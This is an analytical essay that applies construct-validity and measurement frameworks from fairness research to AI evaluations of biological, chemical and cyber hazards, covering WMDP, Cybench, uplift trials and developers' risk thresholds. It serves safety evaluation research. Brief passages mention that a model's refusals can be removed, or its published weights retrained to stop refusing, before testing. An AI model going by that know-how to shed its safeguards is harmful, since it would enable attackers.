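# Measurement frameworks from fairness research applied to AI weapons and cyber evaluations

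## Measurement modeling in fairness research and the hazard tests it can examine

Measurement modeling is a method from the quantitative social sciences for checking whether a number measures what its users think it measures. Psychologists apply it to intelligence and political scientists to ideology, which researchers can't observe directly and have to infer from things they can record. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2021) applied the method to algorithmic fairness, the study of how automated decisions treat different groups of people. They argued that many of the harms in that field arise because a system's builders recorded one thing, treated it as another, and did not check how much the two differed.

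Hazard evaluations, which test whether an AI model could help with a biological, chemical or cyber attack, are open to that mistake too. Evaluators cannot stage an attack to see how much the model helps, so they record something else, such as the share of exam questions it answers correctly. Companies use the results when they decide whether to release a model.

### Need and cost in American healthcare

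Many US health systems run programs that give extra care to patients with complex illnesses. Places are limited, so the health systems rely on commercial risk models to pick the patients who would benefit most. The models' designers reasonably assumed that patients with the greatest needs would benefit most. They then assumed that patients with the highest costs had the greatest needs, and built models that predict a patient's future costs from past costs.

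In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients who received the same risk score from a widely used model. Black patients made up 17.7% of those the model selected for extra care, and the researchers calculated that removing the disparity would raise that share to 46.5%.

This happened because spending depends on both how ill a person is and how easily that person can get care. A patient who cannot get an appointment runs up smaller bills than an equally sick patient who sees doctors often. Black patients had less access to care, so their costs understated their needs. A model could forecast spending very accurately and still choose the wrong people. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, a later paper that returns to the case, calls this fault "label bias", meaning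 that the designers chose the wrong outcome for the model to predict.

Three terms from Jacobs and Wallach describe what happened. A construct is something that people must infer because they cannot observe it directly, in this case a patient's need for care. An operationalization is the procedure that stands in for the construct, here the prediction of future spending. The measurement model is the set of stated assumptions that link the construct to the observed data. For the healthcare models, it amounted to assuming that need equals cost, give or take some error. Stating the assumption plainly makes it easier to question, and it is false because people with equal needs do not always have equal costs.

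COMPAS, a score that US courts use to estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending, has a similar flaw. Its maker, Northpointe, defined recidivism as a new arrest for a misdemeanor or felony within two years. This definition counts people arrested for crimes they did not commit as reoffenders and misses people who reoffend without being arrested. Better statistics cannot fix this, because arrest records leave out crimes that led to no arrest. Jacobs and Wallach argue that the definition makes the score reflect racist policing practices. They cite an investigation that found that COMPAS wrongly rated Black defendants as high risk more often than white defendants.

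### Errors that averaging removes and errors that it does not

The simplest measurement model in the paper concerns a person's height. Someone measures the same person N times with a ruler, and each reading equals the true value plus an error:

ĥₙ = h + εₙ

Here h is the true height, ĥₙ is the nth reading and εₙ is the error in that reading. If the errors are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance σ², the average of N readings has variance σ²/N and converges on h as N grows. The errors cancel because a reading is as likely to be too high as too low.

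Heights that people report on dating websites violate the assumption that errors average to zero. Research that Jacobs and Wallach cite found that both men and women overstate their height, and that men do so more often and by a larger amount. The errors therefore have a mean b above zero, and the average report converges on h + b instead of the true height h. Collecting more reports makes the estimate more precise but does not remove the bias. Because b is larger for men than for women, the reported height gap between the sexes also exceeds the real one.

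In *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, a critique of using language models to grade text, Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) use the standard terms for these problems, treating random error as a matter of reliability and systematic error as a matter of validity. Running a test ten times and averaging the results addresses only reliability.

### Reliability and the seven lenses of validity

Construct reliability is the degree to which similar inputs give similar scores. Jacobs and Wallach illustrate a lack of it with the case of Tim Clifford, a New York teacher with 26 years of experience. A statistical model that inferred teachers' effectiveness from their students' test results gave him 6 points out of 100 one year and 96 the next, though his teaching is very unlikely to have changed that much.

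Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the construct. Jacobs and Wallach divide it into seven aspects, or lenses:

- A measure has face validity if its scores look plausible, which Clifford's did not.
- Content validity means that the operationalization covers all of the construct and nothing else, and combines its parts correctly; arrest counts miss undetected crimes and include false arrests.
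- Convergent validity is agreement with other measures of the same construct, and one teacher's low score counted against it because her principal, her colleagues and her students' parents all rated her highly.
- Discriminant validity means that scores differ from measures of other constructs as much as they should, so a score for medical need that closely follows race is suspect.
- Predictive validity means that scores predict related outcomes that were not part of the test, and the healthcare model fell short here because Black and white patients with equal predicted costs had unequal health.
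- A measure with hypothesis validity bears out what researchers already have reason to believe about the construct, as income, taken as a measure of social status, mostly bears out the link between low status and poor health.
- Consequential validity concerns whether the effects of using the scores are acceptable, though theorists disagree about whether effects belong under validity at all.

Validity is always a matter of degree and depends on how a score is interpreted, so these lenses don't produce a pass or a fail. For example, predicted cost is a poor measure of medical need but may be a very good measure of future spending, so an insurer could budget with the same number that misled the hospitals. The lenses can also conflict. COMPAS would probably agree well with other risk scores that count arrests as crimes, but Jacobs and Wallach warn that such agreement creates "a false sense of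 security", because all those scores share the same defect.

The lenses are much older than the fairness literature. Cronbach and Meehl's *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955) explained the term "construct validity", which a committee of the American Psychological Association had introduced a few years earlier while working out what researchers should establish about a test before anyone publishes it. The committee recognized four types of validity: predictive, concurrent, content and construct. In Cronbach and Meehl's account, an investigator checks predictive or concurrent validity by giving people the test, separately measuring the outcome of interest (the criterion) in the same people, and correlating the two. Construct validity is for cases where no adequate criterion exists. Hazard evaluations are such a case, since nobody has a long record of AI-assisted mass-casualty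 attacks to correlate with test scores.

Samuel Messick, an educational psychologist, later argued that the consequences of using a test are fundamental to its validity. The political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier described how researchers get from an idea to a number. As Chehbouni and colleagues summarize it, researchers start with a background concept, with all its competing meanings, and narrow it to a systematized concept, the precise definition they adopt for their analysis. They then turn that definition into measures, which are specific indicators and scoring procedures, and apply the measures to get scores. Wallach and other researchers have since adapted this four-level scheme for evaluating AI systems.

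### The main kinds of hazard evaluation

Multiple-choice exams are the cheapest hazard evaluations to run. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) presents 3,668 questions as a "proxy measurement of hazardous knowledge" in biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security. WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. According to Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), 1,273 of the questions concern biology and 408 chemistry, which leaves 1,987 for cybersecurity. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores about 25%.

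Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions from threat models, which describe who would cause the harm, with what skills and resources, and by which steps. The cybersecurity threat model, for instance, runs from reconnaissance of a target through finding and exploiting a weakness to keeping control of the compromised machine. Publishing truly dangerous questions would help attackers, so Li and colleagues asked about knowledge that is "a precursor, neighbor, or component" of the dangerous kind and removed every question that an expert flagged as sensitive.

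Expert troubleshooting questions are meant to test practical knowledge that people usually learn by working in a laboratory. The best-known set is the Virology Capabilities Test, which the biosecurity organization SecureBio developed with the Center for AI Safety. Virologists wrote and reviewed its questions, which cover laboratory methods and failed experiments but leave out explicitly hazardous material. The July 2026 version has 279 questions, 172 of which require interpreting an image. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which documents the company's first openly downloadable model, describes the scoring. Each question offers between four and ten statements, and a model gets credit only if it selects every correct statement and no incorrect one. Guessing rarely earns credit under this rule, since a random selection from ten statements is right about once in a thousand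 tries. Human experts scored 21.1% on the 107 text-only questions, and Beam scored 52%. Reflection AI adds that the test does not directly assess whether a model is willing to help with harm, whether laboratory work would succeed, or how much a user's own performance would improve.

To test AI models' ability to carry out cyber attacks, evaluators use tasks from capture-the-flag competitions, in which teams break into deliberately vulnerable software to retrieve a secret string, the flag. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) assembles 40 professional-level tasks from four such competitions, covering cryptography, web security, reverse engineering, forensics, exploitation and a miscellaneous category. In one task, the model faces a login page with a one-time password. It has to notice that the files it received reveal the account credentials, find a programming error in the password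 check, and use both to get in. A program awards 1 point for the right flag and 0 for anything else. Another mode breaks each task into smaller questions and allows partial credit.

The fastest human team's time in the competition is a natural measure of a task's difficulty, and on Cybench it ranges from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. Zhang and colleagues concede that a competition task usually demonstrates a single skill in isolation, while a real intrusion may involve finding several weaknesses and chaining them together. They still consider carefully chosen tasks effective proxies for real hacking.

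Simulated company networks are meant to close some of that distance. An attacker inside one has to move from machine to machine, and may have to do so while detection software and human defenders monitor the network. A developer such as Meta might want such a test because its safety framework lists the automated compromise of a well-protected corporate-scale environment, from start to finish, as a catastrophic outcome. For Code World Model, a model that writes and analyzes software, Meta ran Cybench, ten practice machines from the training platform Hack The Box and a dozen exploitation challenges of its own. Meta acknowledges in its report, partly under the heading of "construct validity", that these are partial proxies and that no test covered a full corporate-style network with realistic identity systems, security controls and defenders.

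Trials with human participants come closest to measuring what most people want to know, which is how much better a person does at a task with an AI model than without it. This difference is called uplift. Reflection AI gave 20 people with no scientific or technical education five hours to write a plan for reconstructing the 1918 influenza virus in a laboratory, though nobody did any laboratory work. Ten of them used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, both openly downloadable models. An expert scored the plans against 14 weighted indicators, and the Kimi K3 group averaged 6.6 points against 0.4 for the Beam group. But 17 of the 20 participants scored zero, and one person earned about 85% of the Kimi K3 group's points.

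Every participant had a model, so the trial compared two models and did not measure uplift in the strict sense. The zeros are still informative, because people working unaided could not have scored lower. For most participants, then, neither model produced any improvement measurable with this marking scheme. The trial tested only novices, so it does not show whether the same would hold for people with some training in biology.

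### What developers do with the scores

Developers use the results mainly to decide whether to release a model. Meta compared Code World Model with three models that anyone could already download. Code World Model answered 78.1% of the WMDP biology questions correctly, against 83.2% to 86.4% for the others, and solved 10 of the 40 Cybench tasks, against 7 to 11 for the others. Meta concluded that the model added no frontier risk beyond what already existed and made it available for download. Reflection AI used the same reasoning for Beam, which it compared with 12 other models. It rated Beam's effect on biological risk as "Limited" and released it, although Beam had tied for third on the virology questions and come first on a related test about human pathogens.

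Both companies made an argument about marginal risk. That argument depends on the differences between models' scores and hardly at all on how high any one score is. A developer can accept that a model outperforms human virologists on a test and still approve its release if models of similar ability are already available.

Li and colleagues intended WMDP for other uses. A score above some threshold could trigger fuller testing, such as having biosecurity experts try to get dangerous help from the model. The questions could also serve as a target for unlearning, a technique that tries to remove particular knowledge from a trained model. If unlearning succeeded, accuracy on WMDP would fall towards 25% while scores on general exams stayed the same.

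### Need and cost in a weapons test

In the healthcare case, the construct was need and the operationalization was cost. For WMDP, the construct is a model's ability to help someone build a weapon or carry out an attack, and the operationalization is the percentage of multiple-choice questions the model answers correctly.

Health care cost and WMDP accuracy are both convenient stand-ins. Obermeyer told Scientific American, in *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, that cost is "available in many data sets" and needs no cleaning. A computer can mark WMDP answers, and any researcher can run the test. Researchers can also publish the test without publishing dangerous instructions.

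Li and colleagues were more careful than the designers of the healthcare models because they called their test a proxy and stated the assumption behind it, which is that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge an attacker would need from it. A high score does not necessarily mean a model is dangerous, because the model may be unable to combine what it knows into the sequence of steps that produces a weapon. Some critics object that the real obstacle is getting materials and equipment. Li and colleagues reply that laboratory automation and outsourcing may reduce that obstacle, and that some kinds of knowledge help people get around it.

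The assumption also holds only if accuracy tracks knowledge. Li and colleagues note that many of the biology questions come from open-access papers that were probably in the models' training data, so a model may recall an answer without understanding the subject. Safety training may also lead a model to decline a question it could answer correctly. Two equally capable models can then receive different scores, just as two equally sick patients had different hospital bills because their access to care was unequal. This kind of error is damaging when a release decision rests on comparing models. Reflection AI ran each of its automated biology tests three times and pooled the attempts, which reduces random scatter but cannot remove an advantage that a model has in every run.

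Obermeyer and his colleagues could expose the healthcare model because they had evidence of illness that was separate from the bills. Li and colleagues looked for a comparable check on WMDP. They tested two models, before and after unlearning, on 122 biology questions they had withheld as too sensitive to publish. Both times, each model's accuracy was close to its accuracy on the public questions. This is reasonable evidence that the public questions can stand in for more dangerous ones. It is weaker evidence about attacks, because both sets are multiple-choice exams from the same project. Comparing them is like checking one set of hospital bills against another. A check like Obermeyer's would need a separate record of how much models help people attempting the task itself. Of the tests described here, trials with human participants come closest to providing one.

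## Defining a dangerous capability before testing for it

Obermeyer and his colleagues knew that their separate record had to contain signs of illness. An evaluator who wants a similar record for a hazard test first has to decide what "dangerous capability" means. Some people use the phrase for the knowledge a model contains, others for what a person can do with the model's help, and others for what the model can do alone.

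In *Position*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) describe how to define a capability before anyone writes a test for it. They adapt Adcock and Collier's method for turning a concept into a measurement. They argue that measuring what generative AI can do resembles measuring ideology or democracy, a problem social scientists have worked on for more than fifty years.

### From an idea to a score

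The scheme's four levels are the background concept, the systematized concept, the measurement instruments (such as question sets, instructions for graders and scoring rules) and the measurements, or scores. The systematized concept must specify which observable things count and how they combine.

Four processes connect the levels. Systematization narrows the background concept to a definition, operationalization turns the definition into instruments, and application applies the instruments to data. Interrogation checks the instruments and scores using the seven lenses of validity, and researchers may return to any earlier level as a result.

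Wallach and colleagues' main example is how much demeaning text a language model produces. The background concept covers every social group and every idea of what it means to demean one. To systematize it, researchers might choose three groups (women, people over 40 and people with disabilities) and draw on linguistics and social psychology to list patterns of language that demean them, such as equating a group with an animal or a disease. Each pattern becomes an indicator, a variable that records how often the pattern occurs in a text. Researchers then add up the indicators.

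The researchers do all of this on paper before deciding who will count the patterns. Sociolinguists are good at spotting them, members of the three groups know how it feels to read them, and crowdworkers cost least but may need more training. The researchers also have to choose which outputs to examine. Text from ordinary use indicates what a typical user will see, while text from people trying to provoke the model is more useful for designing safeguards.

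Separating the definition from the instruments makes faults easier to locate. If the list of patterns omits common slurs, the definition needs repair, but if a bug drops one pattern from the total, the fault is in the software. The separation also lets more people critique the definition. Someone with a disability can object, without reading any code, that the list should include calling disabled people "inspirational".

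### Skipping the definition

Wallach and colleagues argue that machine-learning researchers often appear to jump from the background concept straight to the instrument. Two widely used tests of stereotyping, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, start from a broad definition of a stereotype and leave crowdworkers to interpret it. Workers may disagree about whether a factually true generalization counts as a stereotype, so it is hard to know what the scores measure.

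Tests of mathematical reasoning are somewhat better, because their designers usually decide whether to score final answers or the steps that lead to them. But MATH was designed to measure general problem-solving ability, and FrontierMath was designed to measure AI's potential contribution to mathematical research, yet scores on both are called mathematical reasoning. Researchers have also found that some scores rise and fall with how often particular numbers appear in a model's training data, which should have nothing to do with reasoning.

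The third example is regurgitation, which means repeating training data word for word or nearly so. It needs a definition even though it seems like a plain matter of fact. Researchers have to decide whether a match must be at least 30 tokens (the word fragments that models process) or 50, and whether a translation counts. They must also decide whether to count training data that appears in any use of the model or only what an adversary could extract efficiently. The outcomes of copyright and privacy disputes can depend on these choices.

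None of these examples concerns weapons, but the charge is partly fair for hazard evaluations too. Li and colleagues wrote the WMDP questions from threat models, so they did not go straight from the word "hazardous" to an exam. However, they scored the answers as a plain percentage, which does not reflect those threat models because it gives every question equal weight, whether or not lacking the knowledge it tests is what holds an attacker back.

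### Five meanings of "dangerous capability"

The background concept contains at least five ideas that an evaluator might want to measure:

- Hazardous knowledge is what the model knows about making weapons or attacking computers.
- Uplift to a novice is how much further a person with little training gets with the model than without it.
- Uplift to an expert is the same difference for someone who could already do much of the work.
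- Autonomous attack is what the model can carry out by itself once somebody has given it a goal.
- Risk in the world is the chance and severity of actual harm, which also depends on who has access to the model, what they want, and how well others defend themselves.

A model that knows everything relevant but refuses every request has as much hazardous knowledge as possible, yet it gives no uplift to anyone, novice or expert, who uses it through its developer's website. If the developer publishes the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), someone with machine-learning skills could retrain it to stop refusing, and the uplift might then be enormous. To carry out an attack alone, the model would also need to be able to act over many steps and recover from mistakes. Risk in the world stays low as long as the refusals hold and nobody steals the weights.

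A model that knows all the answers on a multiple-choice exam but refuses to give them can get two accurate but opposite scores. It gets nothing right if the evaluator tests the public version, which shows how the product behaves, and everything right if the evaluator removes the refusals first, which shows what the model knows. Meta deals with this in its April 2026 *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* by typically rating a model before adding safeguards and then judging separately how much risk remains.

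OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), dated September 1, rated the Astra model "Critical", the top level of the company's scale for cyber capability. OpenAI released the model to the public two days later. Its *Safety overview* (2026) explained that the company had significantly strengthened the protections against harmful cyber actions. The rating concerned what Astra could do with the right tools and access, so a reader who took "Critical" to mean "too risky to release" would have misunderstood it.

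### What developers have written down

The Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry body, advises developers in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) to state the skills, tools and resources an attack requires and the kinds of attacker they have in mind, from novices to advanced groups.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) contains one of the most specific examples of such a statement. STREAM is a standard with 28 criteria for how companies report chemical and biological tests. The first requires companies to say which capability each test measures and which threat model it informs, including the type of actor and the kind of misuse. The sample text describes a small group with about $15,000 that wants to make a Tier 1 Select Agent, one of the pathogens and toxins that the US government regulates especially strictly. The group's members have at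 most an undergraduate degree in science or engineering. The text assumes that specialized laboratory technique is a major barrier for many such groups, so a model that gave them accessible PhD-level advice would be a concern.

STREAM grades only how a company reports its tests. McCaslin and colleagues say that a company can meet the standard with a badly flawed test, as long as it discloses enough for outsiders to notice the flaws.

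Meta and OpenAI define their thresholds more loosely. Meta numbers its scenarios and uses "CB" for chemical and biological ones. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels for each type of threat, High and Critical. The table sets these definitions beside the STREAM example and lists the terms they leave undefined. A zero-day is a software flaw that defenders do not yet know about.

| Definition | What would count | Terms left open |
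| --- | --- | --- |
| Meta, Cyber 1 (2026) | Help with breaking into a typically defended environment far more cheaply or quickly, with mass casualties or heavy losses | "typical" security, "significant financial loss" |
| Meta, Cyber 2 (2026) | Automated discovery and exploitation of zero-days in popular software that would take an expert team a month or more to find | "reliable" exploitation, "significantly less cost" |
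| Meta, CB1 (2026) | Spread of known medium-impact weapons to people of low or moderate skill | "medium-impact", "low and moderate skill" |
| Meta, CB2 (2026) | Spread of high-impact weapons, equivalent to known agents, to highly skilled people | "high-impact", "well-resourced" |
| OpenAI, High, biological and chemical | Help that enables novices to create known threats, compared with the tools of 2021 | "meaningful" assistance, "basic" technical background |
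| OpenAI, Critical, biological and chemical | An expert develops a highly dangerous new threat, or the model and its equipment complete the production cycle alone | "highly dangerous" (one example given) |
| OpenAI, High, cyber | Removing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating them from start to finish | "reasonably hardened", "operationally relevant" |
| OpenAI, Critical, cyber | Working zero-day attacks on many hardened critical systems, or new attack strategies devised and executed from a high-level goal | "many", "hardened" |
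| McCaslin and colleagues, sample text | Meaningful assistance to a small, novice group with about $15,000 | "meaningful", "PhD-level", "accessible"; no time limit |

These documents define some terms more precisely than others. OpenAI defines "severe harm" as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Meta rates a model "high" risk if releasing it could "substantially contribute" to a threat scenario, but it defines that phrase only as being "a material factor" in the outcome, which is also vague.

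The same label can also change meaning between editions. The previous edition of Meta's framework (Meta, 2025) defined Cyber 1 as the automated compromise of a corporate network that follows best security practice. In the 2026 edition the target needs only typical security, which makes the scenario easier to reach, but the attack must now cause large-scale casualties or significant financial loss. The central test was also different in 2025, when a model reached the top threshold if it would "uniquely enable" a scenario, meaning the scenario would not occur without that particular model. A model no better than others already available can hardly uniquely enable a scenario, but it may well be a material factor. Meta's report on Code World Model, dated a month after the new edition, still quotes the 2025 definitions.

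Meta also changed CB1. The 2025 edition included a scenario in which people of low and moderate skill could consistently carry out complex laboratory procedures. Meta has replaced it with one about increasing the impact of attacks that would otherwise do little harm. In both editions, the CB1 outcome is about what people become able to do, but the capabilities that Meta lists as enabling it are largely forms of knowledge in the model, such as "graduate level knowledge in biology".

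OpenAI's definition of Critical cyber capability became looser when the company paraphrased it. Its framework requires a model to produce working zero-day attacks "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention". *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) repeated this wording in August, when the company said it could not rule out that Astra qualified. In September, OpenAI announced that Astra did qualify, but this time it described exploiting flaws "across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step". The new wording omits the severity levels, and a model that needs occasional human help would satisfy it but not the original. OpenAI may have been writing for a general audience, but outsiders cannot tell from the announcement which definition it tested Astra against.

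A developer's definition of a dangerous capability may not last. In May 2026, OpenAI still called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026). By August, the company was rewriting it, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

### Baselines and novices

Two of the open choices matter more than the rest, because they can reverse a result.

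Developers measure uplift against different baselines. OpenAI compares a person who has the model with a person who has unlimited access to the tools of 2021, before today's chatbots existed. The 2026 edition of Meta's framework uses two baselines. It decides which outcomes to include by comparing with a world that has no general-purpose AI, but its definition of uplift studies gives the control group "existing AI models" along with textbooks and the internet. A new model that is as helpful as last year's could provide substantial uplift over the tools of 2021 and none over existing models. The marginal-risk argument for Code World Model, which rested on comparing it with other downloadable models, works only if the baseline includes existing models.

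The other choice is who counts as a novice. OpenAI defines a novice as anyone with a basic relevant technical background. The 20 people in Reflection AI's trial had no scientific or technical education, so they did not meet that definition. Most of them scored zero, but this is weak evidence about whether the same models would help novices as OpenAI defines them.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found similar gaps across the industry. It scored the frameworks of 12 developers on 65 criteria, and no developer reached 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable condition. The scores reflect whether a commitment exists in writing and involve some subjective judgment, so they are evidence that definitions are missing, not that testing is careless.

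Developers have reasons for leaving terms open. Meta wrote in 2025 that the science of evaluation was not robust enough to give definitive numbers for uplift, and that senior staff would approve the final assessment. It also withholds the detailed steps of its threat scenarios for security reasons. That is sensible, but part of the systematized concept then exists only in a committee's judgment.

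By 2026 Meta had set some numerical thresholds for cyber capability. A model stays at "moderate or lower" risk if it solves fewer than 75% of simple capture-the-flag challenges in every category, with ten tries at each. Otherwise, Meta moves on to harder tests and looks for "reliable and consistent success". Its example for Cyber 1 is a model that gets through one realistic corporate network undetected, again with ten tries. This rule errs on the side of caution, but it doesn't measure reliability, since most people would not call one success in ten reliable. Meta gives no comparable cutoff for chemical and biological capability.

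### "Meaningful help to a novice" as a definition

OpenAI's threshold for novices is a good example to work through because it depends so much on how "meaningful" is defined. The choices and numbers below are invented for illustration, and a biosecurity specialist might well choose differently.

The definition needs a group of people, a comparison, a time limit and a task. The people can be those in the STREAM example, who have undergraduate degrees and $15,000. The comparison can be the one OpenAI uses, between groups that have the model and groups that have only the tools available in 2021. Neither source gives a time limit, so suppose it is six months. The task has to be a harmless laboratory project that requires broadly similar skills, because nobody can run the real task.

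Next come the indicators. A group that is making progress should be able to plan the project, understand the technical literature, do the laboratory work, and notice and fix failures. Specialists set a standard for each skill in advance. They then judge the groups without knowing which ones had the model, and record 1 if a group meets the standard and 0 if it does not. Suppose the results look like this:

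| Skill | Groups that succeed with 2021 tools | Groups that succeed with the model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Planning | 50% | 90% |
| Understanding the literature | 60% | 90% |
| Laboratory work | 10% | 10% |
| Fixing failures | 20% | 60% |

How much the model helped depends on the rule for combining the four rows. The average success rate rises from 35% to 62.5%, but averaging assumes that strength in one skill makes up for weakness in another. An excellent plan does not make up for a group's inability to do the laboratory work. Judged only by the weakest skill, the model made no difference, because that success rate stays at 10%.

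If the project takes all four skills, the figure that matters is the share of groups that succeed at everything. Treating the four successes as independent gives:

With 2021 tools: 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.006

With the model: 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.0486

The rate of complete success therefore rises from 0.6% to about 4.9%. In reality, a group that is good at one skill is probably good at the others, so it would be better to count complete successes directly. But at these rates, only about one group in 167 would succeed without the model. A trial large enough to measure that would be very expensive, which helps explain why evaluators use exams instead.

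"Meaningful" still needs a cutoff. The gain of 4.3 percentage points, or roughly eightfold, would not count as meaningful if the cutoff were five points, but it would if the cutoff were a twofold increase. The sensible choice depends partly on how many groups would try. The expected number of successes rises from 0.06 to about 0.5 with ten groups, and from 6 to about 49 with a thousand.

Suppose the evaluators choose doubling, and add a floor of 1% so that a rise from one in a billion to two in a billion doesn't count. Under the completed systematized concept, a model gives meaningful help to a novice if at least 1% of such groups master all four skills within six months, and if that share is at least twice what it would be with the tools of 2021. The definition is now specific enough for people to object to any particular term in it.

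The definition also makes it easier to see what a cheaper test can establish. McCaslin and colleagues include a sample cutoff for a multiple-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting. Science undergraduates score 60% on it, so a model that scores lower almost certainly lacks expert-level troubleshooting skill, while a higher score calls for further tests. That reasoning is sound for troubleshooting, but a low score does not rule out meaningful help. If the model in the table gave no help with fixing failures, that row would stay at 20%, yet complete success would still rise from 0.6% to 1.6%, which is more than double and above the floor. The exam also measures the model's answers rather than what a group does, which is what the indicators measure, so an evaluator who relies on it has to assume that a novice can turn good advice into good laboratory work.

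### Disputes about values and disputes about facts

Jacobs and Wallach describe fairness as an essentially contested construct. People can agree on every fact about a score such as COMPAS and still disagree about whether it is fair, because they have different views of what fairness requires. Wallach and colleagues make contestedness part of content validity, so checking a test includes finding out whether people disagree about the concept it is meant to measure.

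"Dangerous capability" is contested in a similar way. Two evaluators could accept every number in the worked example and still disagree about whether the model is dangerous. One might prefer the 2021 baseline because the public is exposed to everything AI has added since then. The other might prefer today's models as the baseline because a company should answer only for what it adds. They could also disagree about the cutoff. Someone who cares most about avoiding the worst outcomes will want a low one, and someone who worries that a cautious model would turn away legitimate researchers will want a higher one. More testing will not settle either dispute. It would help if the people who bear the consequences, such as public health officials and working biologists, could argue about the definition directly, which is hard when they are shown only a finished test.

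A capability is a claim about what would happen across many attempts, by certain people, against certain targets, compared with some alternative. Somebody has to choose the people, the targets and the alternative, even though the result of any one attempt is a matter of fact. Whether a weapon works or a piece of code breaks into a server doesn't depend on one's politics, as the fairness of a hiring system may. This is clearest for cyber attacks, where a program can check whether the model retrieved the flag. Tests for regurgitation involve a similar choice, because somebody has to decide how long a factual match between two strings of text must be before it counts.

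The reply does narrow the argument. Many of the open terms in the developers' definitions are vague rather than contested. OpenAI could settle what "reasonably hardened" means by publishing a list of security measures, and that choice would raise few conflicts of value. Nearly everyone also agrees that a mass-casualty attack would be terrible, whereas people who argue about fairness often disagree about the goal itself. The conflicts of value are mostly about the baseline, the cutoff, and how to weigh help for attackers against help for defenders and researchers.

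Another objection is that evaluating AI isn't social science, so a social-science framework doesn't apply. Wallach and colleagues answer that people often use generative AI for subjective, human tasks and its use is spreading widely. They conclude that many of its capabilities and effects are tied to people and society, so measuring them is a new type of social science. This answer fits uplift very well, since uplift concerns what people manage to do. It fits less well when a model finds and exploits software flaws by itself, because that task is neither subjective nor social.

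The case for writing the definition first does not depend on calling the work social science. Wallach and colleagues cite a precedent in computer engineering, the IBM System/360 of 1964, whose designers separated the computer's logical structure from its physical construction. They also warn against giving AI systems tests designed for humans without adapting them. Several developers' thresholds refer to "PhD-level" knowledge or advice, but a model that passes a doctoral exam in biology lacks the years of laboratory work that a person who passes it has usually done.

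## Content validity and coverage of the path to harm

A written exam leaves out several things that a biological attack would require, including years of laboratory work. The framework treats such gaps as a matter of content validity, which Jacobs and Wallach divide into three parts. One is whether people agree on what the construct means, and they don't agree on what "dangerous capability" means. Evaluators can check a test for the other two as long as someone has written down a definition of the construct.

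A test has substantive validity if it draws on everything researchers think is related to the construct, and on nothing else. Jacobs and Wallach give the example of socioeconomic status, which depends on wealth, education and occupation as well as income. Measuring it by income alone would rank a wealthy artist with low earnings too low.

A test has structural validity if it combines its components the way they combine in the world. One widely used model of teachers' effectiveness assumes that a student's test score is roughly the district average plus a weighted sum of the effects of current and past teachers. The relationship is more complicated for many students, so the model would be open to objection even if test scores captured everything a good teacher does.

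A hazard test can fail by omitting a step that attackers have to complete, or by testing every step and then adding up the results in a way that misrepresents how attacks succeed.

### Steps that exams and short tasks leave out

Substantive validity can be checked by looking for questions that cover each step of the threat model. Li and colleagues published enough about WMDP to make this possible. Their biology threat model begins with the idea for an attack, goes through repeated rounds of designing, building and testing an agent, and ends with its release. WMDP has questions specifically about building and testing, but release comes up only in questions about historical weapons and attacks, because Li and colleagues decided that anything further would be too sensitive.

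The cybersecurity questions cover all four stages of an attack. Li and colleagues write that the hardest stage is often finding a flaw in a valuable target and writing code to exploit it, which may take years. But their exploit-writing tasks were very simple, so a checklist of stages would overstate the coverage.

Practical skill is harder to cover. Troubleshooting questions such as those in the Virology Capabilities Test measure part of a laboratory worker's tacit knowledge, but someone who reads the right diagnosis still has to carry out the repair. Other tests remove more of the difficulty by using multiple-choice questions. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) points out that real attackers face open-ended problems without a set of options.

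Many steps in a biological attack have little to do with biology. *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models I* (Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues, 2025) divides a bacterial attack into nine categories of activity and 117 tasks. The largest category, with 24 tasks, is acquisition, which includes finding equipment, premises and people as well as the bacteria. Other categories cover choosing a target and avoiding detection. Ackerman and colleagues argue that existing tests don't cover these operational steps well, and that the steps interact with the biological ones because different production methods call for different security measures. They also report that models gave a lot of operational help in their earlier experiments, but confidentiality prevents them from describing those experiments, so readers can't weigh that evidence.

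They also mention that access to a capable model may make a person more confident of succeeding, and so more likely to try, an effect that any test of ability would miss.

The biggest omissions in tests of cyber attacks are long operations and active defenders. In its tests of Code World Model, Meta gave models 15 minutes per attempt and two tools, a command line and Python. It chose the limit because successful attempts usually finished well before it, which is a fair reason for the models it was testing. But a 15-minute test can't cover an intrusion that lasts for days, and Meta lists coordinating long attacks among the abilities its tests underrepresent. Nobody was defending the machines either, so an attack that worked in the tests may fail in a real company.

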